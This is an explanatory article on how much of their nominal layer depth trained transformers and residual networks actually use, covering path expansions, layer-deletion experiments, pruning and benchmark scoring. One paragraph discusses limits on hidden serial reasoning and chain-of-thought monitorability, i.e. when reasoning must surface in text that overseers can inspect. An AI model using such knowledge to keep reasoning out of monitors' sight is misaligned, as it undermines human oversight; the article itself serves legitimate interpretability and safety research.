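# Effective and Nominal Depth in Trained Language Models

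## Layers, sequential steps and what it means to use depth

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through each layer of a stack in turn to predict the next token. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. The number of layers, which designers fix before training, is the model's nominal depth, written L. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, L is 80. Effective depth is a looser term for how much of the nominal depth a trained model uses, and researchers have measured it in ways that can give different results.

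### Inside a layer

The model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of often several thousand numbers. Each token position then has a running vector of the same length, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it through two sublayers. The first, attention, scores the current position against itself and every earlier position, then brings in a mix of information from those positions, weighted by the scores. The second, an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network), then transforms the vector at each position separately.

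Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the usual design as four equations, for layers numbered from 0 to L − 1:

$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l))$$
$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$
$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$$
$$h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $l$, and Norm rescales the vector at each position to a standard size. Each sublayer reads a rescaled copy of the stream but adds its output to the unscaled original, which is why the design is called pre-norm. After the last layer, the model rescales $h_L$ once more, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities.

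What one layer adds, $u_l = a_l + m_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$, is its layer update. Substituting each equation into the next gives

$$h_L = h_0 + u_0 + u_1 + \dots + u_{L-1}.$$

Taken alone, this line makes the network look flat: an embedding plus 80 corrections, and nobody cares in what order a sum is added up. But each $u_l$ is a function of everything already in the stream. With two layers, the full expression is

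$$h_2 = h_0 + u_0(h_0) + u_1\big(h_0 + u_0(h_0)\big),$$

and the second layer's input contains the first layer's output.

How much that matters is a question one can put exactly. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, split the second update into what the layer would have written anyway, $u_1(h_0)$, and a remainder:

$$\delta = u_1\big(h_0 + u_0(h_0)\big) - u_1(h_0).$$

If δ is zero, the two layers compute independently, even though one follows the other. (Extending this idea to all the layers gives a picture of the network as a collection of paths of different lengths.) In a real pre-norm model δ is almost never exactly zero, partly because Norm divides by the size of the whole vector, so anything one layer adds slightly changes the input to every later layer. Kim and Lim found that even in untrained models from Pythia, a family of open models with published training checkpoints,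 δ for neighbouring layers averaged 0.30 to 0.43 of the size of the later layer's update. The architecture alone therefore creates some dependence between layers. This dependence is not enough to establish serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of layers in which each needs the previous one's output and the chain matters to the result.

### The ceiling on sequential steps

Within a forward pass, information can move from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones, but not from higher layers to lower ones. Attention moves information between positions using the states produced by the previous layer, so a pair of positions gets, as *The Recurrent Transformer* (2026) puts it, essentially one interaction per layer. In a model with L layers, a chain in which each layer's result feeds another therefore has at most L links. A longer prompt gives the model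 more to do in parallel but does not raise this limit.

When the model writes a token, that token enters at the bottom of the stack and another L layers can work on it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that this is the only way a result from a late layer can reach an early one in a transformer. An 80-layer model that writes 500 tokens can perform up to 40,000 layer-steps in sequence, but only the choice of each token carries information from the top of the stack back to the bottom. This matters for safety because a long enough piece of sequential reasoning must pass through text that a person or a monitoring program can inspect, although Korbak and colleagues add that nothing guarantees the text will be understandable.

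Two-part questions illustrate the limit. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that language models asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" do well if they can first write down that the performer is John Lennon, but often fail if they must answer immediately. Questions that require combining several facts or relations in sequence are called multi-hop questions. Newer models can manage more hops without writing down intermediate steps. In an informal test of 24 prompts, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without …* (Subramani, 2026) put the limit at about four or five hops for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two or three for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. One prompt required a model to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and find the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly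 every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the prompt described Belgrade only as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, Astra dropped to 70% and Sol to zero. Subramani thinks Astra is a looped model, which runs some of its layers more than once, and suspects that the loop explains much of the gap. For such a model, L would have to include the repeated runs.

A layer is a rough unit of depth, because it is unclear whether a normalisation step should count as one, and attention is deeper than a single matrix multiplication. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead counts elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, along the longest path that avoids any interpretable intermediate step. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n operations by this measure, since pairs can be added in parallel.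 For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the path has at most 11,322 + 20 log₂ T operations, where T is the number of tokens in the context, or 11,662 at the longest context the model supports. Nearly all of these operations are independent of context length. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives a rule of thumb for standard transformers with L layers and a residual stream of width d, which is L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17). For 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, this gives 80 × 86 = 6,880. Layer count is therefore a fair proxy when comparing ordinary transformers, but a poor one for unusual designs.

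Theorems also limit what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute, but it is easy to read too much into them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer with fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems that very shallow logic circuits can solve if it answers without writing intermediate steps. With T written steps, it can solve anything that a circuit of T gates can. These results apply as inputs grow without limit. Chen, Peng and Wu proved that an L-layer model cannot compose L functions in sequence whenever $Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$, where H is the number of attention heads per layer, d here is the width of a head, p is the number of bits per number and n is the input length. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cautions that this bound applies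 only when n is astronomically large. For a single layer with 32 heads of width 128 at 16 bits, the left side is 65,536, so the inequality holds only from n = 2²⁵⁶ tokens. In practice, the limit comes from the model's wiring, and a trained model may stay far below it.

### Three networks with four layers

Suppose three small networks have four layers each and all answer their questions well. To keep things simple, ignore the side effects of Norm.

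The first follows pointers. Its prompt lists the arrows A→C, C→F, F→B and B→D, and the task is to find the symbol four steps from A. Each layer finds the arrow that starts at the symbol now in the residual stream, erases that symbol and writes the arrow's target. The second layer cannot find C's arrow until the first has written C, and each later layer depends on the one before it in the same way, so the serial depth is four.

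In the second network, every layer uses only the original question and adds a noisy vote for the same answer. Suppose each vote adds 1 point on average to the right answer's lead over its rival, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. Four votes then give a mean lead of 4 with a standard deviation of 2, so the network answers correctly 97.7% of the time. This is ensemble averaging, in which the errors partly cancel. The serial depth is one because no vote depends on another.

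The third network must produce a four-digit code as a single token. The first layer looks up the first digit from the question and writes it to its own part of the residual stream. The second, third and fourth layers do the same for the other digits, and the output step combines all four. The serial depth is again one, but removing any one layer leaves the code incomplete.

| Network | Serial depth | One layer deleted | Two layers swapped | All four run side by side on the same input |
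|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointers | 4 | Stops at B, wrong | No change | Gets no further than C, wrong |
| Votes | 1 | 97.7% falls to 95.8% | No change | No change |
| Digits | 1 | One digit missing, wrong | No change | No change |

Deleting a layer ruins both the pointer network and the digit network, so deletion alone cannot distinguish a chain of four steps from four separate pieces of work. Swapping layers does not reveal the chain either. The pointer layers are identical, so exchanging two of them changes nothing, even though the computation is as sequential as four layers allow. Any one vote can be removed with little effect, but the votes matter together, since a single vote is right only 84.1% of the time. "Important", "removable" and "sequential" are thus different properties, and evidence for one does not settle the others. Kim and Lim note that in real models, a layer may interact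 weakly with the rest and yet removing it may do a lot of damage, because its own contribution may be large. Csordás and colleagues describe the later layers of Llama 3.1 70B in a similar way, as doing work that is important but mostly independent.

The pointer network's serial depth comes from its method, and a different network could answer the same question another way. It could use one layer to join each arrow to the next, turning one-step arrows into two-step arrows, and another layer to join those into four-step arrows. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough to follow k hops in a similar pointer-following task. This saves no layers at four hops, but six layers are enough for sixteen. Small transformers found such solutions in training, learning up to 4 hops with four layers, up to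 8 with five and up to 16 with six. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) gives a simpler case, deciding whether a string of n zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A model can do this in log₂ n layers by combining pairs, then pairs of pairs.

Not every task can be compressed into so few layers. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) studies a series of artificial two-symbol languages with increasingly long ordering dependencies, and shows that transformers without position information need one more layer for each successive language. Still, the number of steps a person counts in a question is an unreliable guide to the number of layers that must work in sequence, and this includes the four or five hops in Astra's case.

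### Intervening on a trained model

Researchers cannot read serial depth directly from a real model's weights, so much of the evidence comes from interventions. They run a prompt normally and record the internal states, then run it again with something changed and compare the results. To delete layer $s$, for instance, they set $h_{s+1} = h_s$ and run the remaining layers from there. Csordás and colleagues measure how much such a deletion changes the final prediction, as evidence of the layer's importance, and how much it changes the updates of later layers, as evidence of their dependence on it. They also replace the state at a single token position with an average over many texts to find the last layer at which the model still needs information from that token.

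All these methods share a weakness. Removing a layer may give later layers inputs unlike any that occurred in training, and they may fail for that reason even if they don't depend on what the missing layer computed.

To say how far a prediction has moved, researchers often use KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For an original prediction P and a changed prediction Q it is

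$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

summed over all tokens x in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two are equal. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and a second token 0.1, and after an intervention the figures are 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23. The top token is still the same, so a test that checks only the top answer would register no damage. The order matters too: with P and Q exchanged, the result is 0.31. And not everyone uses it for everything. Csordás and colleagues compare intermediate predictions with the final one by KL divergence, but measure the effect of a deleted layer by the ordinary geometric distance between the two sets of probabilities, because it made for clearer plots. Figures from different experiments often cannot go on one scale.

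### What "effective depth" has meant

Researchers have used the term, or conclusions about it, for at least these things:

- The typical length of the paths through the network that do most of the work, where a path may bypass many layers.
- The number of layers that must stay in place for the model to keep its performance.
- The extent to which layers have to run in their given order, as opposed to swapped around or side by side.
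- The layer at which the model's final answer first becomes readable from the residual stream.
- The number of layers whose updates change the residual stream by more than a little.
- The length of the chains in which later layers really build on earlier ones, which comes closest to serial depth.
- The share of L that counts as effective on one of these measures, which *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) compares across models of different sizes.
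- Adaptive use of depth, which *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) defines as effective depth that grows with the difficulty of the task.

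## Residual networks as collections of short paths

The idea that a deep network might work mostly through short paths comes from image recognition. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues introduced residual networks, or ResNets, in which each block adds its output to a running sum, much as a transformer layer does. Earlier designs had no running sum, and beyond a certain depth extra layers often made them worse even on their training images. ResNets trained well at 152 layers and more. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) proposed that they did so because a ResNet is a collection of paths of many lengths and training relies on the short ones.

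### Counting the paths

The two-layer expansion given earlier extends to three blocks, with $h_0$ now the state that enters the first block and $u_l$ what block $l$ adds:

$$h_3 = h_0 + u_0(h_0) + u_1\big(h_0 + u_0(h_0)\big) + u_2\Big(h_0 + u_0(h_0) + u_1\big(h_0 + u_0(h_0)\big)\Big).$$

At each block, information from the input can go through the block or take the skip connection around it. A network with three blocks therefore has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths from input to output. One path skips every block, three go through one block, three go through two, and one goes through all three.

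With n blocks there are $2^n$ paths, of which $\binom{n}{k}$ pass through exactly k blocks. Path lengths therefore follow a binomial distribution with mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2, like the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin. The main network in the paper has 110 layers grouped into 54 blocks, which gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ paths with an average length of 27 blocks. More than 95% of these paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks, and only one passes through all 54.

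Deleting a block leaves only the paths that skip it, exactly half of the total. A network without skip connections has only one path, and deleting any layer breaks it.

### Deleting and reordering blocks

Veit and colleagues trained the 54-block network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and then removed one block at a time without retraining. They did the same with the layers of a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without skip connections. Removing any layer of VGG raised its error to about 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Removing most blocks from the ResNet made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the few downsampling blocks, which shrink the image, and removing one of these raised the error modestly. A 200-layer ResNet trained on the much larger ImageNet behaved similarly.

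When Veit and colleagues removed several blocks at random, error rose smoothly with the number removed. With ten blocks gone, the network still had 2⁴⁴ paths, about a thousandth of the original number (the paper's figure of a millionth is a mistake), and its error was around 20%, compared with about 6% for the intact network. Error also rose smoothly when they swapped random pairs of blocks, even though swapping creates paths that never existed in training.

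They explained the tolerance by asking which paths a deletion destroys. A path of length x survives the removal of d blocks only if all x of its blocks are among the n − d that remain, so the surviving fraction is

$$\frac{\binom{n-d}{x}}{\binom{n}{x}}.$$

For n = 54 this gives:

| Path length in blocks | 1 block deleted | 10 blocks deleted | 20 blocks deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 9% |
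| 10 | 81% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.04% | under 0.000001% |

Deletion therefore removes a much larger share of long paths than of short ones. Veit and colleagues found a drop in performance that they judged slight for up to ten deletions and a severe drop at twenty, which fits the idea that performance depends on the short paths. But the formula does not predict those results, because it does not specify how much error should follow from losing 90% of the paths of length ten.

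Nor do the survivors stay as they were. If the middle block of the three-block network goes, the output becomes

$$h_0 + u_0(h_0) + u_2\big(h_0 + u_0(h_0)\big).$$

The last block remains, but it now receives a different input and may add something different. Counting the paths through it as intact assumes that this change doesn't matter much, which is part of what the experiment was meant to test.

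### Which paths carry the gradient

A network learns by small adjustments that follow the gradient, a measure of how a slight change in each quantity inside the network would change its error. Training computes the gradient backwards, from the output to the input. For this backward calculation, the paths really do add up. If $J_l$ is the matrix of derivatives of $u_l$ at the state it received, the chain rule gives the derivative of $h_3$ with respect to $h_0$ as

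$$(I + J_2)(I + J_1)(I + J_0) = I + J_0 + J_1 + J_2 + J_1J_0 + J_2J_0 + J_2J_1 + J_2J_1J_0,$$

with one term for each of the eight paths.

To find out which path lengths contribute most to the gradient, Veit and colleagues ran batches of images forward through the whole trained network. In the backward pass, they picked k blocks at random and sent the gradient through those blocks and around the others. They measured the size of the gradient that reached the input, repeating this 1,000 times for each k, and found that it fell roughly exponentially with the path length, k. They then multiplied the average size at each length by the number of paths of that length to get that length's total contribution. Almost all of the gradient came from paths 5 to 17 blocks long, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

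A simple calculation shows how so few paths can dominate the gradient. Suppose each block on a path cuts the gradient to a quarter of its size. The total gradient from paths of length k is then proportional to $\binom{54}{k}(1/4)^k$. This gives the same distribution as before, except that a path now enters each block with probability 1/5 instead of 1/2. The mean path length falls from 27 blocks to 10.8, and paths of 5 to 17 blocks account for about 97% of the total.

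There are two problems with reading this as a measure of effective depth. First, multiplying the number of paths by their average gradient size ignores direction, and gradients along paths of the same length may cancel or reinforce one another. Second, and more important for sequential computation, the term $J_2$ stands for a path through one block, but its value depends on $h_2$, which already contains the outputs of both earlier blocks. A short gradient path can therefore run through a block that needed the outputs of several earlier blocks to perform its computation.

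### Training with blocks missing

Veit and colleagues also trained a new network without long paths. For each batch of images they used only 23 of the 54 blocks, so path lengths centred on 11.5, in line with the gradient result. The network reached 5.96% error, compared with 6.10% for the network trained in full, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This experiment bears more directly on serial depth, because no chain longer than 23 blocks could form in any batch. If every block was equally likely to be picked, any three particular blocks appeared together in only about 7% of batches, so the network had little opportunity to learn a procedure in which one block needs the result of another specific block. Good accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore does not require a long fixed chain, though the ordinary network may have learned one anyway.

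The training procedure resembles one that Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, had introduced shortly before. In stochastic depth, each block has a probability of staying active for a given batch. Numbering the blocks from 1 to n, they set the probability for block l at

$$p_l = 1 - \frac{l}{n}(1 - p_n),$$

so that it declines steadily from near 1 at the first block to $p_n$ at the last. They chose $p_n = 0.5$, which leaves about 40 of 54 blocks active on average. After training, every block runs, with its output scaled by its survival probability.

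Stochastic depth cut training time by about a quarter and reduced a 110-layer network's error on CIFAR-10 from 6.41% to 5.25%. It also made a much deeper network worth using. With normal training, a 1,202-layer network had 6.67% error, worse than the 110-layer one, but with stochastic depth its error fell to 4.91%, the lower of the two. The method didn't improve results on ImageNet, where a 152-layer network had 21.98% error with it and 21.78% without it after 120 passes through the data. Huang and colleagues offered two reasons for the improvements. Shorter networks let a stronger gradient reach the early layers, and training a random selection of blocks each time amounts to training up to $2^n$ networks that share their weights.

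Veit and colleagues tested whether training with stochastic depth makes blocks less dependent on one another, so that the network better tolerates their deletion. They found only a slight improvement, mostly at the downsampling blocks, and took this as a sign that blocks in an ordinary ResNet already depend little on any single other block. Engineers still use stochastic depth for this purpose. *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025) uses it to train image networks that can skip layers after deployment.

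### How well the word "ensemble" fits

An ordinary ensemble averages the answers of several separately trained models. The paths of a ResNet are much less separate. Each block lies on half of them, so a fault in one block affects half the paths. Veit and colleagues say that residual networks are not strict ensembles, and Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, also call the analogy inexact because the paths share parameters.

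Another obstacle is mathematical, since applying a block to a sum does not generally give the same result as applying it to each part and adding the results. Suppose two blocks act on a single number, with $u_0(x) = x$ and $u_1(x) = \max(0, x - 1.5)$, and the input is $h_0 = 1$. The first block adds 1, which makes 2, and the second adds 0.5, so the output is 2.5. Taken separately, the path that skips both blocks contributes 1, as does the path through the first block alone. The two paths through the second block contribute 0, because each gives it an input of 1. The four paths therefore sum to 2. The missing 0.5 belongs to no path, because the second block adds it only when it receives both contributions together.

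Dherin and Munn worked out what the expansion looks like when the blocks are smooth functions. If a factor λ multiplies every block's output, then

$$h_n = h_0 + \lambda \sum_i u_i(h_0) + \lambda^2 \sum_{i<j} u_j'(h_0)\,u_i(h_0) + O(\lambda^3).$$

The first sum is a real ensemble of n one-block models, each applied to the original input. The second multiplies the derivative of a later block by the output of an earlier one, which is different from running the two blocks in sequence. For two blocks and λ = 1, this second-order term is a first approximation to δ, which Kim and Lim use to measure how much one layer's update depends on the previous layer.

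Dherin and Munn present their result as confirming the ensemble view, and it does show that a deeper network contains more terms. But the later terms can be neglected only when λ is small enough, and in a standard residual network λ is 1. The number of terms at order k also grows at least as fast as $\binom{n}{k}$, which they say is why very deep networks without normalisation become unstable.

In *Multi-Residual Networks*, Abdi and Nahavandi (2016) tried to build the ensemble deliberately by putting several functions in parallel in each block, all applied to the same input, while keeping the total number of parameters roughly constant. A 14-layer network with ten functions per block had only six blocks in sequence, compared with 54 in a 110-layer ResNet, but their error rates on CIFAR-10 were close, at 6.42% and 6.37%. There was a limit to how shallow the network could be, since an eight-layer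 network with four functions per block had 9.28% error, against 7.75% for a 24-layer ResNet of the same size.

Abdi and Nahavandi take the match at 14 layers as support for the ensemble view. It is better evidence that the task does not need 54 sequential steps, because a deep network might still spread the same work over a long chain of layers.

### The rival account: iterative refinement

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, pointed out that the ensemble explanation leaves unclear how a block keeps working when deletion or shuffling changes its input. They proposed that the blocks within a stage (a run of blocks between two changes of image size) all work on the same set of features. The first block makes a rough estimate and the others improve it. On this account, deleting a block gives the next one a slightly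 worse version of the input it expects, and swapping two blocks changes only the order of the corrections.

They stated this as a condition on averages. If $a_i^k$ is the value of feature i after block k and $A_i$ is its final value, then the average of $a_i^k - A_i$ over many images should be zero at every block. In a 50-layer ResNet tested on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, this average was close to zero in the first three of the four stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In the last stage, the early estimates were too low. The shrinking spread is weak evidence, since any running sum tends to approach its total as fewer terms remain, whether or not the terms are corrections.

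Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave a more testable version. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. When the updates are small,

$$\mathcal{L}(h_n) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{n-1} u_j(h_j) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_j}.$$

Training lowers the loss, so it should push each block's update to point against the gradient of the loss. Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the angle between update and gradient in four kinds of ResNet and found that, on average, the updates pointed against the gradient at every block, most clearly at the later ones.

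In a ten-block ResNet without downsampling, the first few blocks changed the state by up to twice its original size, and removing them severely damaged performance. Most later blocks made small changes, and removing one had little effect. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that ResNets build new representations early and refine them later.

If the later blocks repeat one kind of correction, they should be reusable. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block of a trained 110-layer network 20 more times, scaling down its output to keep the state from growing out of control. Accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only about 51 such images, and the loss on the whole test set got worse. They also trained a 110-layer network that reused one block for most of each stage, with separate normalisation at each use. Its error was 6.62%, compared with 6.99% for an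 ordinary 38-layer network with about as many parameters and 6.13% for an ordinary 110-layer one.

Refinement and short paths both predict that a network will keep working when blocks are deleted or swapped, but they can differ completely in serial depth. An old method for finding the square root of 2 starts from a guess x and repeatedly adds $(2/x - x)/2$ to it. Starting from 1, the next guesses are 1.5, 1.41667 and 1.414216. If a network has five blocks that each perform one such step, deleting any one of them leaves an answer correct to 11 decimal places, and swapping them changes nothing, as with the pointer network. Yet each step needs the result of the one before. If all five blocks read the starting guess instead, each adds 0.5 and the network arrives at 3.5. A network can therefore lose any single block without noticeable harm and still compute its answer through a chain of several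 steps.

### Paths through a transformer

The path picture also features in the debate about language models, many of which, like ResNets, tolerate the loss of some layers. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) cite the short gradient paths in ResNets as one reason to doubt that nominal depth is a good guide to how many distinct states a transformer passes through. But they warn that a low score on their measure does not mean layers go unused. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) uses ensemble averaging to explain how loss falls with depth.

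Paths are harder to count in a transformer because each attention sublayer has several heads working in parallel, each with its own pattern of which positions to read from. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) counts paths in a network made only of attention and skip connections. With H heads per layer, a path has H + 1 options at each layer (one of the heads or the skip connection), and $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ paths pass through exactly l of the L layers. With 80 layers and 12 heads in each, the average path passes through 80 × 12/13, or about 74 layers. Treating each layer as a single block would give 40. The network is the same under both counts, so we can't infer its effective depth from the typical path length without knowing how much each path contributes.

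Dong and colleagues argue that short paths dominate in such networks because a long path through attention alone quickly makes all token positions alike. They add that the paths in this "ensemble" depend on one another, since each head lies on many of them, and that MLPs slow this process of positions becoming alike. Their argument therefore applies less strongly to a full transformer, which includes MLPs.

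In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, setting normalisation aside. Once the attention patterns are fixed, each head in these models is a linear operation, so the output is exactly the sum of the contributions from all the paths. Two layers with 12 heads each give one direct path from the input token to the prediction, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through one head in each layer. To measure the effect of the two-head paths, Elhage and colleagues recorded a two-layer model's attention patterns from a normal run, then reran the model with those patterns while limiting how many heads a path could include. The two-head paths had little effect on the loss.

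The model's serial depth is still greater than one, because it also contains induction heads, which continue sequences that have appeared before. Suppose a text contains "green lantern" and later the word "green" again, with each word a single token. A head in the first layer marks every position with the token that came before it. At the second "green", an induction head in the second layer attends to the position marked "green", where the token is "lantern", and raises the probability that "lantern" comes next. It needs the first head's mark to find that position. The path expansion nevertheless counts this as a path through one head, because the first head affects only where the second one attends, and fixing the attention patterns leaves that influence out. Elhage and colleagues state explicitly that their test omits this kind of dependence.

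Gradients can also understate how much an induction head depends on an earlier head. When the induction head attends to one position with near certainty, a slight change in the earlier head's output hardly changes that attention. Elhage and colleagues note that the gradient is then small even though the output is essential.

A full transformer cannot be expanded exactly in this way because of its MLPs, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard model. Their activation function is non-linear, so they behave like the second block in the numerical example, whose response to two contributions together was greater than the sum of its responses to each separately.

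## What survives when layers are removed

Because models with MLPs can't be expanded exactly into paths, researchers often study depth in full-size language models more directly, by deleting layers and testing what the model can still do. Engineers also delete layers to make models cheaper to run, and call it layer pruning. Some of the best-known evidence that language models underuse their later layers comes from this work.

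### Choosing which layers to delete

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, start by choosing how many layers to remove, n. They run sample texts through the model and, for every possible block of n consecutive layers, compare the residual stream entering the block with the stream leaving it. Their measure is the angular distance,

$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+n}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+n}\|}\right),$$

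which is 0 when the two vectors point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are opposite. They measure it at the last token of each text, the only position whose state depends on the whole text, and average over many texts. Then they delete the block with the smallest distance and pass its input straight to layer $l+n$. If the block hardly turned the stream, that layer receives nearly the input it would have had anyway. The last step, which is optional, is healing, brief further training that repairs the mismatch left by the deleted layers.

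Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, score each layer separately. Their Block Influence score is

$$BI_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+1}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+1}\|}\right],$$

averaged over texts and over all token positions. They delete the layers with the lowest scores, which need not be next to each other. For a single layer at a single position, the two scores carry the same information: a cosine of 0.95 gives a Block Influence of 0.05 and an angular distance of 0.10.

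The scores can disagree about longer blocks, because several small turns may add up or cancel. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, a layer's update tends to partly cancel the one just before it, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between the two. The sum of two equal-sized updates at that angle is about 11% shorter than it would be if they were at right angles. The angular distance across the block reflects this cancellation, but separate scores for the two layers do not.

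Neither score measures whether a change is useful. In a pre-norm model, the residual stream vector also grows longer from layer to layer. Men and colleagues show that in an untrained model its length grows roughly with the square root of depth, while each sublayer's output stays about the same size. Later layers therefore turn the stream by smaller angles even before training. The last layer of a trained model is an exception. Deleting it from Llama-2-7B raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) from 7.60 to 13.37, and deleting only its MLP raised it to 12.35.

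*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) selects attention heads for removal if they put most of their attention on the marker at the start of the text. Removing these heads, most of which are in deeper layers, hardly affects accuracy. According to *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), recent work on Llama and Qwen models found that which layers look redundant can change substantially with the objective used to score them.

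### Accuracy holds while the loss rises

Gromov and colleagues pruned seven open models with 32 to 80 layers: three sizes of Llama-2, two of Qwen, Mistral 7B and Phi-2. They then healed the pruned models by training small added matrices on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text from the C4 dataset, with the original weights frozen. Llama-2's original training used more than 2 trillion tokens, so healing added less than 0.02%.

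The main test was MMLU, a large set of four-option questions on academic and professional subjects. As more layers were removed, accuracy stayed almost flat and then dropped abruptly to about 25%, the level of guessing. The drop came when about 45–55% of layers had been removed from the Llama-2 models, 35% from Mistral 7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from the Qwen models. Llama-2-70B could lose 32 of its 80 layers with little effect on its score. Healing helped only modestly, mostly by delaying the drop slightly.

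Without healing, the loss on new web text jumped to the level of random guessing at about the same point as the accuracy. With healing, it rose slowly and in proportion to the number of layers removed, and for Llama-2-70B this continued until at least 80% of the layers were gone. The healed model therefore still predicts ordinary text fairly well with 60% of its layers removed, although it answers MMLU questions no better than chance. With 20% removed, its MMLU score is almost intact, but its text predictions are already worse.

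Llama-2-70B got worse with any amount of pruning on two other tests, GSM8K and HellaSwag. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems with written solutions, and in HellaSwag the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short passage. Gromov and colleagues thought later layers might matter either for complicated computation or whenever a model has to write many tokens before answering. To separate these explanations, they had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU. Accuracy again stayed flat at first as layers were removed, so they favoured the first explanation. This is a weak test, because the intact model scored only about 43% when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with about 69% when it answered directly. The written steps may have contributed little to its answers.

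### How a multiple-choice score can hide damage

On a test like MMLU, the scoring program usually compares the probabilities of the four options and ignores all other tokens. Suppose the intact model gives the right letter a probability of 0.60 and the others 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. After pruning, these fall to 0.02, 0.01, 0.006 and 0.004, and the remaining 96% goes to tokens that are not answers. The program marks both models correct, although the loss on the right token has risen from 0.51 to 3.91. If the pruned model had to write its own answer, it would almost always write something other than the right letter.

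Men and colleagues removed 9 of the 32 layers from a version of Llama-2-7B with its weights stored at reduced precision. Perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8, but the MMLU score barely changed, from 43.2% to 43.4%. Removing the same number of layers from the ordinary version lowered MMLU from 45.4% to 44.0%, but the score on XSum, a test of summarising news articles, fell from 19.4 to 0.7. When they removed a similar share of layers from Llama-2-13B, its XSum score fell less, from 23.5 to 17.6. They suspect that errors accumulate as a model generates text and that larger models tolerate them better.

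Averages over many tests can hide damage too. Men and colleagues report that pruned Llama-2-7B kept 86% of its average score over 13 benchmarks. But a model that guessed every answer on MMLU would get 55% of Llama-2-7B's score there. On WSC, a two-option test, the intact model scored exactly 50%, the same as guessing, so damage from pruning would not be expected to lower its score.

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored each version on the same MMLU questions in three ways. Two methods used the probabilities of the answer options or of their text, and the third let the model write until it gave an answer. Under the first two, only deleting the earliest layers lowered scores much. Under the third, deleting middle or later layers also caused substantial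 drops. The third method also required the model to stay coherent and give its answer in a form that the scoring program recognised, so these drops do not show that the model had lost the relevant knowledge.

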